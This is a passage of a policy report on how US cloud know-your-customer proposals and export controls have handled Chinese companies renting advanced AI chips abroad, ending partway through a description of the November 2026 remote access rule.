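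The rest of the difference comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which it describes as about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That puts the lawful supply at around 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives a total of nearly 1.9 million, about a third of it smuggled. More than half of the median estimate rests on assumptions about undetected cases.

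These totals leave out rented chips. If Tencent had all 15,000 chips in Japan and ByteDance's plan went ahead in full, their contracts and INF Tech's would come to about 53,000 Blackwell chips, or some 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, but it is a poor guide to the total number of rented chips because it includes only contracts that reporters found and could quantify, and nothing for Alibaba.

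Adding the rented and smuggled amounts could also count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's documented smuggling cases include missing chips as well as chips that investigators have traced to China. Suppose that 10,000 missing chips are in an undisclosed Malaysian building, where Chinese customers use them over a network. Those chips should be counted only as rented. Megaspeed's chips could be in this position, and a usage record from the building would show whether they are.

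### Which cases would a provider's report have revealed earlier?

Journalists revealed most of the rental cases, working from tenders, company filings and people who knew about the contracts. Megaspeed is the exception, since officials were investigating it more than a year before the New York Times wrote about it. Some officials may have known about the other contracts too, but no government announced them and no law required the providers to report them.

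A reporting duty would have made the biggest difference in Indonesia. Indosat knew that its customer, INF Tech, was a Shanghai company that wanted more than 2,000 chips. It could have reported both facts when it signed the contract, before INF Tech had trained anything. The ByteDance plan is similar, provided that ByteDance used its own name in dealing with Aolani Cloud.

In the Osaka case, a report would have helped only if Datasection had been required to name the company that would use the chips, not just the intermediary. The Malaysian data centre with the 300 servers would have reported a local company with local directors, unless the law also required it to trace the offshore parent. Even then, the provider might have had to rely on whatever the customer chose to tell it. Shenzhen University's purchase was too small to reach any threshold meant for large models.

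Megaspeed is the hardest case for a reporting duty because the provider is the suspect. A company secretly sending servers to China would be unlikely to report it, and could invent customers to account for the missing chips. Inspections can also fail. Tom's Hardware mentions smugglers who removed the chips from servers after inspectors had left. Officials would need to check the provider's reports against figures, such as the chip maker's sales and the power company's meter readings, from companies with no stake in the deception.

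## What did the United States propose that cloud providers report?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and file a report when one of them trained a large AI model. The rule never took effect. The identity checks came from an order by President Trump and the training reports from one by President Biden, so the two parts had different legal bases when Trump returned to office.

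### From cyberattacks to AI training

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It dealt with foreign attackers who briefly rent American servers and move on before investigators can obtain the records. O'Brien (2021), his national security adviser, said it closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The order, which does not mention AI, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules on identity checks, record keeping and cutting off abusers.

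Commerce took three years to publish a proposed rule. It asked for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments, but had not proposed a rule when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of that order added a duty to report foreign training of certain large models. It also made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers, who would have to verify customers and pass on the same reports. On 29 January 2024, Commerce combined the two presidents' orders in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

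Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In this case, President Obama had declared the emergency in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Biden placed his order under it in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), which he sent to Congress the day he signed the order.

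That choice of law is one reason why the reports concern only foreign customers. It probably also explains the awkward name for the models that providers had to report, which refers to "capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The order relied on an emergency about cyberattacks, so it had to describe AI models by their use to a cyberattacker, even if officials had other fears about them.

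### Who has to check and report

The duties apply to any "US person" that offers IaaS. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person. A Chinese company's Californian subsidiary is therefore not foreign, although the provider still has to check whether foreign individuals own or control it.

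An American company's foreign branches count as part of the company, but Commerce excluded its foreign subsidiaries. Some commenters had argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order. An American cloud company therefore has to file reports about a Malaysian data centre if it runs the site through a branch, but may not have to if it sets up a Malaysian company to run it. The text leaves unclear whether the Malaysian company would still have duties as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's services.

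Commerce defined "infrastructure" broadly, to include free trials, virtual servers, whole machines, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their users), proxy services and the systems that look up a website's address. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* called this definition "expansive". The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition had no "coherent and rational scope". Commerce could only estimate that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, and it reached the higher figure by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country.

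This breadth makes sense for tracing cyberattacks but much less sense for AI training, because a proxy service has no large cluster of chips to rent out.

An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties. A foreign reseller is a foreign person that holds an account with an American provider to resell its service. Commerce has little direct power over foreign resellers, so it proposed to let American providers deal only with those that ran their own customer checks. A provider that learned a reseller had no such checks would have to take steps to close the account, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. The i2Coalition complained that the definition of a provider ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information.

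### The Customer Identification Program

Each provider and foreign reseller has to write and follow a Customer Identification Program, the proposal's name for a customer check. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it collects:

- the customer's name, including every name under which a company does business
- its address, the country whose law it is organised under, and the places from which it will use the service
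- how it pays and where the money comes from
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which it logs in, with dates and times

The provider then checks this information, using documents or other methods, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out as too burdensome. The programme must set out when the provider will refuse, restrict or close an account it cannot verify. The provider must keep records for two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it. The rule is about foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, so Americans would have to answer questions too.

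The provider must also identify the customer's beneficial owners, which the proposal defines as individuals who have "substantial control" over the customer or own at least 25% of it. This definition suits a shell company with one person behind it better than a subsidiary of a large listed company in which no individual owns more than a few per cent. For such a subsidiary, the provider has to decide who has substantial control, a phrase on which Commerce was still asking for comments. The provider could end up recording the name of a director but not the parent company.

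Each year the provider sends Commerce a certification that describes how it verifies customers and detects training runs. It also reports the number of customers, details of any foreign accounts it has not verified, and a list of its foreign resellers. Commerce can require the provider to supply a copy of its written programme within ten days. The provider or reseller keeps the files on individual customers until investigators ask for them.

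### What triggers a training report

A provider must file a training report with Commerce, without waiting for a request, when it has "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a model of the defined type.

"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in US export control rules. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, it includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from wilful blindness. A provider that suspects what a customer is doing therefore cannot avoid the duty to report by deciding not to ask.

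The words "could result" are harder to apply. Suppose a foreign customer rents 40,000 linked H100s and tells the provider that it will use them to run a chatbot. The provider knows that the same chips could train a very large model. Read literally, the proposal requires a report. Under a narrower reading, the provider would have to report only if there were some sign that the customer intended to train a model.

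Commerce gave four examples of transactions that a company would have to report, and they favour the narrower reading:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
- An American company is training a smaller model for a foreign client when it learns that the model will qualify after all.
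- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on computers housed in another firm's building. The company doing the training files the report, and the owner of the building does not.

In each example, someone has already planned or begun to train a model. A provider worried about penalties might still report every large foreign customer, and Commerce would then have to separate the training runs from other computing work.

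The proposal does not require providers to report inference, so a foreign company could serve a finished model to millions of people from American machines without the provider having to tell anyone. Fine-tuning may require a report, because the proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data. If a customer downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it for a day, whether the provider must report it depends on whether officials count only that day's computation or all the computation ever used to train the model.

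### Which models count

To be reportable, a model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it must also have capabilities that could "aid or automate" parts of a cyberattack. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. Commerce's list of cyberattack capabilities includes finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up passwords or access (social engineering), and generating disinformation.

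Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that this could include every sufficiently large model. A model that writes fluent emails can help with social engineering, and one that is good at programming can look for vulnerabilities. The customer's intentions make no difference, so providers would have to report a French laboratory training a general assistant on the same terms as a contractor for a foreign army. A dual-use foundation model still counts as one even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

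In practice, providers would have used a simpler test, which was whether a model met technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish in separate interpretive rules. Commerce said these conditions might include the amount of computation used in training, but it gave no threshold. Commenters therefore had to judge the reporting duty without knowing how many training runs it would cover.

Biden's order had set a temporary test. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a bit length for these operations, an ambiguity that TPP avoids. At the H100's 16-bit speed, a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach that capacity, so a model trained on 76,000 of them for 90 days, using about 2 × 10^26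 operations, would not qualify. At the chip's 8-bit speed, about 51,000 are enough, and the same model would qualify.

Providers can apply a test based on computation before a model exists, but they cannot use it to tell which models would be useful for cyberattacks. The long list of cyber capabilities would therefore have had little effect on which training runs providers reported.

### What the report contains and when it is due

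The report repeats most of the identifying information from the customer check, and adds the place from which the request to train the model came. It names the "ultimate beneficial owner" if that is someone other than the customer. It then describes the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of chip
- policies for protecting the finished model's parameters from theft
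- any security breach in the past four years that exposed a model's parameters or source code

The list does not include the model's purpose, its training data or any test results. BIS could ask for more information afterwards, and the provider would have 15 days to reply. A provider would probably have to rely on the customer to answer some of the standard questions, such as the one about past breaches.

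The provider must file within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A signed contract is enough to start the 15-day period, so the report can arrive before training begins. This largely avoids the late warnings that would result if providers had to report only after the computation was complete.

A foreign reseller sends its report to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider must forward it to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a provider finds signs that a reseller is failing to report, it must ask for proof that the reseller has complied or corrected the failure. If the reseller does not do so, the provider must suspend its service.

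### Restrictions, exemptions and penalties

The proposal also sets out how Commerce could use what Trump's order calls "special measures" to cut off foreign customers. The Secretary of Commerce could ban or set conditions on accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of selling those services to people who do. The Secretary could also act against everyone in a foreign country if a significant number of people there were doing so. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and to legitimate business. A measure would expire after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

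Training a large model is not a ground for a special measure, so even if a report showed that a Chinese company was training the world's largest model, Commerce could not have used this power without evidence of cyberattacks. It could have recommended precautions to the provider, or reviewed the transaction under separate rules on foreign threats to information technology supply chains. The proposal would mainly have let the government monitor a rival's training runs, with only limited power to stop them.

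A provider could obtain an exemption from the customer checks if it ran an approved programme to detect and prevent abuse. Commerce would consider how well the programme detects warning signs, whether the provider helps law enforcement, and whether it shares information with other companies. Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have to file training reports.

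The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Renting 4,000 chips for 90 days at $4 per chip-hour costs about $35 million, so a provider that failed to report such a contract, if it qualified, could be fined up to about $69 million. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules could face a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

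### The Singapore subsidiary under the proposed rule

In the example at the start, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 4,000 H100s in Malaysia through a reseller. Suppose the cloud provider is an American company that operates the machines through its own branch, and the reseller is from Singapore. The reseller has to verify the subsidiary and keep a file on it, wherever the chips are. If the subsidiary answers honestly, the file shows that engineers will log in from China, but it does not have to name the Chinese parent.

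Commerce receives no training report, because the job comes to only 10^25 operations. This assumes that Commerce would have kept 10^26 as its threshold.

Suppose that the subsidiary rents 40,000 chips, enough to pass 10^26 operations in 90 days, and that Commerce has dropped the condition about the cluster's capacity. The subsidiary signs the contract on 1 March and plans to train from 1 April to 29 June. The reseller must report to the American provider by 16 March, and the provider must report to Commerce by 31 March, the day before training begins. Commerce learns the subsidiary's name, the size and dates of the job, the type of chip and where the request came from. If the request came from Shanghai, that may be a better clue to who is behind the job than the ownership information.

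Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* observed that the proposed rule does not, on its face, apply to providers outside the United States.

| Who operates the machines in Malaysia | Customer check on the subsidiary | Training report for the 40,000-chip job |
|---|---|---|
| An American company, through a branch | Yes, by the reseller | Yes, sent through the American company |
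| An American company's Malaysian subsidiary | Only if it counts as a reseller of its parent's service | Only if it counts as a reseller of its parent's service |
| A Malaysian company using American chips | No | No |

The last row describes the most important of the real cases. Indosat and Datasection are not American companies, so the rule would have required no report about the chips they rented to INF Tech and Tencent. It could have applied to Shenzhen University's purchase from AWS, since the Chinese intermediary would have had to verify the university if it held a reseller account. But that contract was far too small to require a training report. The proposal, which Commerce designed to stop the abuse of American cloud services, would have left a large gap in the government's knowledge of who was renting American chips.

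### What became of the proposal

Commerce stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). ITIF shared Commerce's aim but predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a separate rule under which American companies would report on themselves. Every quarter, a developer would have to tell BIS about any training run of more than 10^26 operations that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The owner of a cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second would also have to report it. The rule would not have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. BIS relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect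 information about industries that matter to national defence. BIS had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports and the specific instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

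Trump's own 2021 order remained in force. Days before the revocation, the White House message to Congress *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* still listed it among the orders that had amended the cyber emergency. In June 2025 Trump amended the emergency again instead of ending it. The Commerce Department is therefore still instructed to make cloud providers check customers' identities and keep records, and it may still restrict abusive customers.

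Trump's 2021 order probably does not also authorise the government to require training reports. Nothing in it asks providers to report what their customers compute, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the proposal traces the training reports to section 4.2(c) of Biden's revoked order. However, the Bureau listed Trump's order and not Biden's among the regulation's legal authorities, which might suggest that the whole proposal could stand without Biden's. A president who wanted to revive the training reports would have a more secure legal basis in a new order under IEEPA.

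Commerce appears to have neither finalised the cloud proposal nor formally withdrawn it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, records no step since the consultation closed. The summary of notable developments to the end of June 2026 in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) does not mention the proposal either, but this is weaker evidence because the summary is selective. Because the rule was only proposed, American cloud providers have never had to file the training reports it describes.

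The government addressed rented computing again in November 2026, this time through export controls. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement in the remote access rule is tied to the chips, so it can apply to a data centre that no American company owns or operates.

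## How did export law treat rented chips before November 2026?

Until November 2026, US export law usually did not regulate a foreign company's rental of a restricted chip. The law controlled the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rented chip does not move. From 2023 BIS narrowed this gap several times, but most of its measures dealt with the company that bought the chips and gave officials little information about the customers who rented them.

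### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009, BIS replied to a company that had asked how the export rules applied to grid and cloud computing. BIS (2009) concluded that the rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The machine stays where it is while the customer sends it data and receives results. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual, that would still be an export.

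The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed. BIS reasoned that the user gets the main benefit when results leave the country. A user abroad could not be the "exporter" either, since the rules reserve that term for someone in the United States. On this reasoning, a foreign customer could train a model on American servers and download it without making the provider an exporter, unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent.

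BIS recognised an exception for weapons. Under a separate provision, Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS held that this provision covered cloud computing. The company had told BIS that providers cannot see what their customers are running, and a provider in that position will rarely know that its service is assisting such work. BIS also warned that Treasury Department sanctions might require a licence for services to some countries and people.

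BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to an online store that let customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. Because no software left the server, no licence was necessary, even for foreign government users of certain encryption programs.

An advisory opinion answers one company's question on the facts that the company gives. BIS can revise its view without Congress, and it warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. Even so, the position lasted, and under it a ban on selling a chip to a company did not by itself stop the company from renting the same chip.

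In the invented example from the start of this account, a US supplier ships 4,000 H100s to a Malaysian company, which needs no licence to receive them. Months later, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company starts using them over a network. This requires no licence, because the chips have not crossed a border or changed owner since they arrived. If the subsidiary had tried to buy the chips and install them in the same building, the supplier would have needed a licence, and BIS would probably have refused it.

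### The headquarters rule of 2023

That refusal would have rested on a requirement that BIS added in October 2023. The first chip controls, a year earlier, had covered shipments to China and Macau, so a Chinese company could still buy chips for a data centre elsewhere. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if it knows they are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country of concern. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial.

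BIS said it wanted to stop such companies from setting up "cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training AI models. Its example was a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China. The rule therefore covered Chinese companies that owned data centres abroad, but not those that only rented chips there. Indosat could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to INF Tech because Indosat is Indonesian.

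This rule requires disclosures about who owns the buyer, but nobody has to tell BIS who will rent the chips after the sale. Before a sale, the buyer has to satisfy the exporter about who its parent is. If the parent is in a country of concern, the exporter applies to BIS and names the buyer before shipping anything. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to analyse the ultimate beneficial ownership of all their customers.

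BIS knew about the remaining gap, and in the same document it asked the public what further rules it might need for IaaS customers who develop large models and how a provider would recognise such a customer. It also asked whether companies could get enough information to establish where a foreign party had its headquarters. Three months later, Commerce proposed customer checks and training reports for American cloud providers, but under the president's emergency powers rather than export law.

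### Data centres that agreed to report

Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024), the operator of a data centre abroad could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if American officials had approved the operator in advance. In return, the operator had to disclose a great deal about its customers.

With its application, the operator gave BIS a list of current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this. The operator also described its dealings with organisations on the Entity List, its plans for logging and monitoring, and how much computing each intended use required. A cloud provider also explained how it controlled its tenants' access. The operator's government had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the chips.

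After approval, the operator reported to BIS twice a year. Each report could include:

- an inventory of the chips, with the dates on which they arrived and who received them
- a description of how the operator was using its computing capacity
- a list of current customers and what each of them used

Reports were due on 15 July for January to June and on 15 January for July to December. BIS could inspect the records on site. It could also make approval conditional on a promise not to supply more than a set amount of computing to entities or countries of concern.

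The reports would have given BIS more regular information about renters than any other measure before November 2026, but too late to serve as a warning. If a customer began a 90-day training run on 1 July, it would finish on 28 September, and the report would be due three and a half months later. The approval process might have given earlier notice if the renter was already on the list of potential customers.

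The scheme was also voluntary, and BIS expected only ten applications. It was open only to data centres in places where advanced chips already needed a licence, excluding countries under an arms embargo. Advanced chips did not need a licence for Malaysia in 2024, so the data centre in the example could get them without telling BIS anything.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to extend this bargain to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule applied the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to all countries. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, eighteen allies would have faced almost no restrictions. Most other countries would have had a cap on chip imports, which providers could have raised by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting rules. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds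 AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the rule split the data centre authorisation into a universal and a national version.

Data centre operators would again have made the disclosures to BIS, as a condition of getting more chips. Operators in places like Malaysia would have had a reason to accept, because without approval the cap would have limited how many chips they could get.

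Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it two days before 15 May 2025, the compliance date for most of the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the published regulations at that time, a year after the announcement. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

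The withdrawal also made it unclear whether the headquarters rule still applied. BIS had moved the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide requirement, which it then stopped enforcing. Exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to supply buyers such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that they did, because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Until further notice, however, genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using or servicing their chips.

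Exporters had therefore spent just over a year unsure about the headquarters rule, one of the main controls on Chinese companies abroad. The rule had never covered companies that rented chips, so the answer made no difference to them.

### The May 2025 guidance on training

On the day that Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published a policy statement that updated the earlier advisory opinions. BIS (2025) warned that three activities might need a licence if those involved knew that the resulting AI model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

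- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in a country of concern
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, for the same kind of training
- providing support or services for such training, if the provider is a US person

The second item is the biggest change from 2009. BIS defines a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or end user of an item, so a chip might need a new licence without leaving its rack. This opened a way to regulate chips already abroad, but only when the provider knew about both the Chinese customer and the weapons or military intelligence use. A company training a commercial chatbot was not affected, and the statement did not mention inference.

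The statement did not require routine reports. If a provider learned of a prohibited use, it had to apply to BIS before going ahead; otherwise it had nothing to disclose. BIS said, however, that companies could not "self-blind" to avoid the requirement. It also threatened to put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List, even if they had broken no rule.

BIS published advice for chip exporters alongside the statement, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing* summarises it. Before shipping, an exporter should get a written attestation from the data centre that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS sees the attestation only if it asks for it. Exporters should check sites that can supply 10 megawatts or more more carefully, since these might give countries of concern a large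 amount of computing. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 10 megawatts is enough for about 7,000 chips. The 4,000 chips in the example need 5.6 megawatts, so a site with just enough power for them would not get the extra review.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

BIS first asked exporters to name remote users in a rule that relaxed the controls, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). On 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to ship certain chips from the United States to China and Macau, and began to decide case by case. The rule covers Nvidia's H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

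To qualify, the exporter has to give BIS information that often only the recipient has. With the licence application, or at the latest before shipment, it provides:

- a list of intended remote IaaS users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there
- the recipient's description of the customer checks it will use to keep out prohibited users
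- confirmation that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party under certain other restrictions such as the Entity List, will get remote access

The recipient, or another party that knows the users, supplies the list to the exporter, which passes it on to BIS. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that nobody will transfer the parameters of a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorisation. This condition still applies to the model after the rental ends. Many Chinese developers publish their models. Read literally, the condition would prevent them from publishing any model trained on these rented chips unless BIS agreed.

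BIS seems to have expected little work from applicants. It estimated that the changes would add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Tracing the ultimate parents of a large cloud provider's customers would take far longer.

Under the rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. For most of 2026, the requirements for a Chinese company to use an H200 therefore depended on where the chip was and who owned it.

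| How the company uses the chip | Licence | What BIS learns about users |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it from a US exporter for a data centre in Shanghai | Required; decided case by case | The buyer, the intended remote users in the eight listed places or with parents there, and the planned customer checks |
| Buys it through its subsidiary for a data centre in Singapore | Required; presumption of denial | The buyer |
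| Rents it through its subsidiary from a Malaysian owner | Not required, unless those involved know of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Nothing |

These rules are hard to defend as a policy on remote access. BIS asked for a list of remote users when the chips were going to China, where American officials have the least chance of checking it, but asked for nothing when a Chinese company rented the same chips in Malaysia, where an inspection would be easier to arrange.

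### How could BIS check a condition about remote users?

Checking a condition on who may use a chip remotely takes different evidence from checking a condition on where the chip is. An inspection can show how many chips are in a building, and shipping records show who bought them, but neither shows who logs in. Only the host, the company that runs the machines, has the account records that connect a chip to a customer.

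In 2009, exporters could send some computers abroad without a licence provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, either in person or over a network. A company wrote to BIS arguing that nobody could tell which user was on which computer in a cloud, because software moves work to whichever machine is free. BIS agreed, and decided that the restriction did not apply to cloud computing where a user might be on several systems at once and access to each one could not be distinguished.

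That technical excuse is much weaker for large AI jobs. A customer who rents thousands of linked chips for months has them reserved, and the provider bills for them. The provider may still not know who is behind the account.

Suppose a data centre in Shanghai gets H200s under the January 2026 rule, and its exporter lists 20 intended remote users. A year later, the data centre takes on another customer, a shell company working for the Chinese military. The exporter's list was accurate when filed, and an inspector would find every chip in place. BIS would need the data centre to find out who the shell company works for and report it.

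The January rule provides for a description of the host's checks and a list of intended users at the start, but it sets no schedule for updating the list. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but did not explain how it would do so inside a Chinese data centre. The twice-yearly customer lists in the 2024 data centre authorisation came closer to what such a condition needs. BIS would still have depended on an operator to report customers whose discovery could lead to the operator losing its approval. Officials had the right to inspect records on site, which gave them some means of checking the reports.

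### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to change the law instead of relying on conditions attached to chip sales. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, to let BIS control remote access as it does exports, re-exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, three days before the H200 rule took effect.

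The House text, printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, although the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

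Part of the definition is broader than its supporters suggested. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text has no list of countries, so BIS could also use it against a French laboratory if the Secretary found a serious risk. But the definition is narrow in another respect, because it covers only people who use the chips from another location. It would not cover an engineer who travelled to Malaysia, as the four engineers who carried their training data to Kuala Lumpur in suitcases did, and then worked at a terminal inside the data centre.

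The Senate version, S. 3519, has a different scope. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the two bills in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which names specific controlled goods, software and technology |
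| Services | Any network connection, including cloud services | IaaS only |

IAPS supports the Senate's choice of items but considers its definition of services too narrow. The Senate bill would cover renting bare machines but not managed platforms, where the provider runs the machines and supplies training tools, and the customer uploads its data and code. A company might use the same chips and produce the same model either way. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the definition, including services for training, fine-tuning or running AI models.

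#### Arguments for and against a new law

Supporters of a statute argue from BIS's own view that supplying computing capacity is not an export. On that view, BIS can regulate rentals only indirectly, through conditions on the chips or through rules that apply when someone knows of a link to weapons. A statute would let BIS regulate the rental itself, including for chips that left the United States years ago, and would prevent a later administration from settling the question by issuing another opinion. To show the stakes, IAPS cites reports that China could get remote use of 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its total computing power for advanced AI by about 60% in 2026. The 670,000 figure is more than five times the roughly 120,000 in the contracts that journalists have documented and quantified, so it depends heavily on rentals that nobody has described publicly.

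The main argument against the bill is that it may be too broad. IAPS itself warns that an overly broad version would risk giving the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The House text appears to cover finished applications used over the internet, and therefore access to American AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted such access without the new law, through a letter to the American developer Anthropic about two of its models. IAPS found it unclear whether existing law allowed this, and suggests that Congress could use the bill to decide what BIS may do with models. That seems better than leaving the limits to letters sent to individual companies.

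Others might object that the bill is unnecessary because BIS issued the remote access rule of November 2026 without it, by attaching a licence requirement to the chips. This weakens the claim that BIS can do nothing without Congress, but a rule tied to chips still applies only when there is an export, re-export or transfer. The 22 House members who voted against the bill gave no reasons in the debate, where all four speakers supported it.

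The bill would also do less than some of its supporters claimed. Representative Amo said that it "demands that the administration act", but access counts as remote access only if the Secretary decides that it poses a serious risk. An administration that did not want to control rentals could decline to make that finding. The House text also does not require cloud providers to verify or report their customers. Its reference to negligence might push providers to check customers, since a careless provider could face a civil penalty for letting in a banned user. BIS would still have to add a reporting duty to its regulations to learn who the users were.

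The Senate bill was still in committee when IAPS made its recommendations in mid-2026, and neither version appears to have become law since.

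## What does the US remote access rule of November 2026 require?

Under the remote access rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a US licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from countries of concern. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it takes on such customers. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any of five countries, regardless of who will use them.

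BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must follow it while BIS collects comments and considers changes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that the Commerce Department used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue it without asking for comments first.

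### When section 744.24 requires a licence

The control on remote access is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or a computer containing one, or transfers it within a foreign country.
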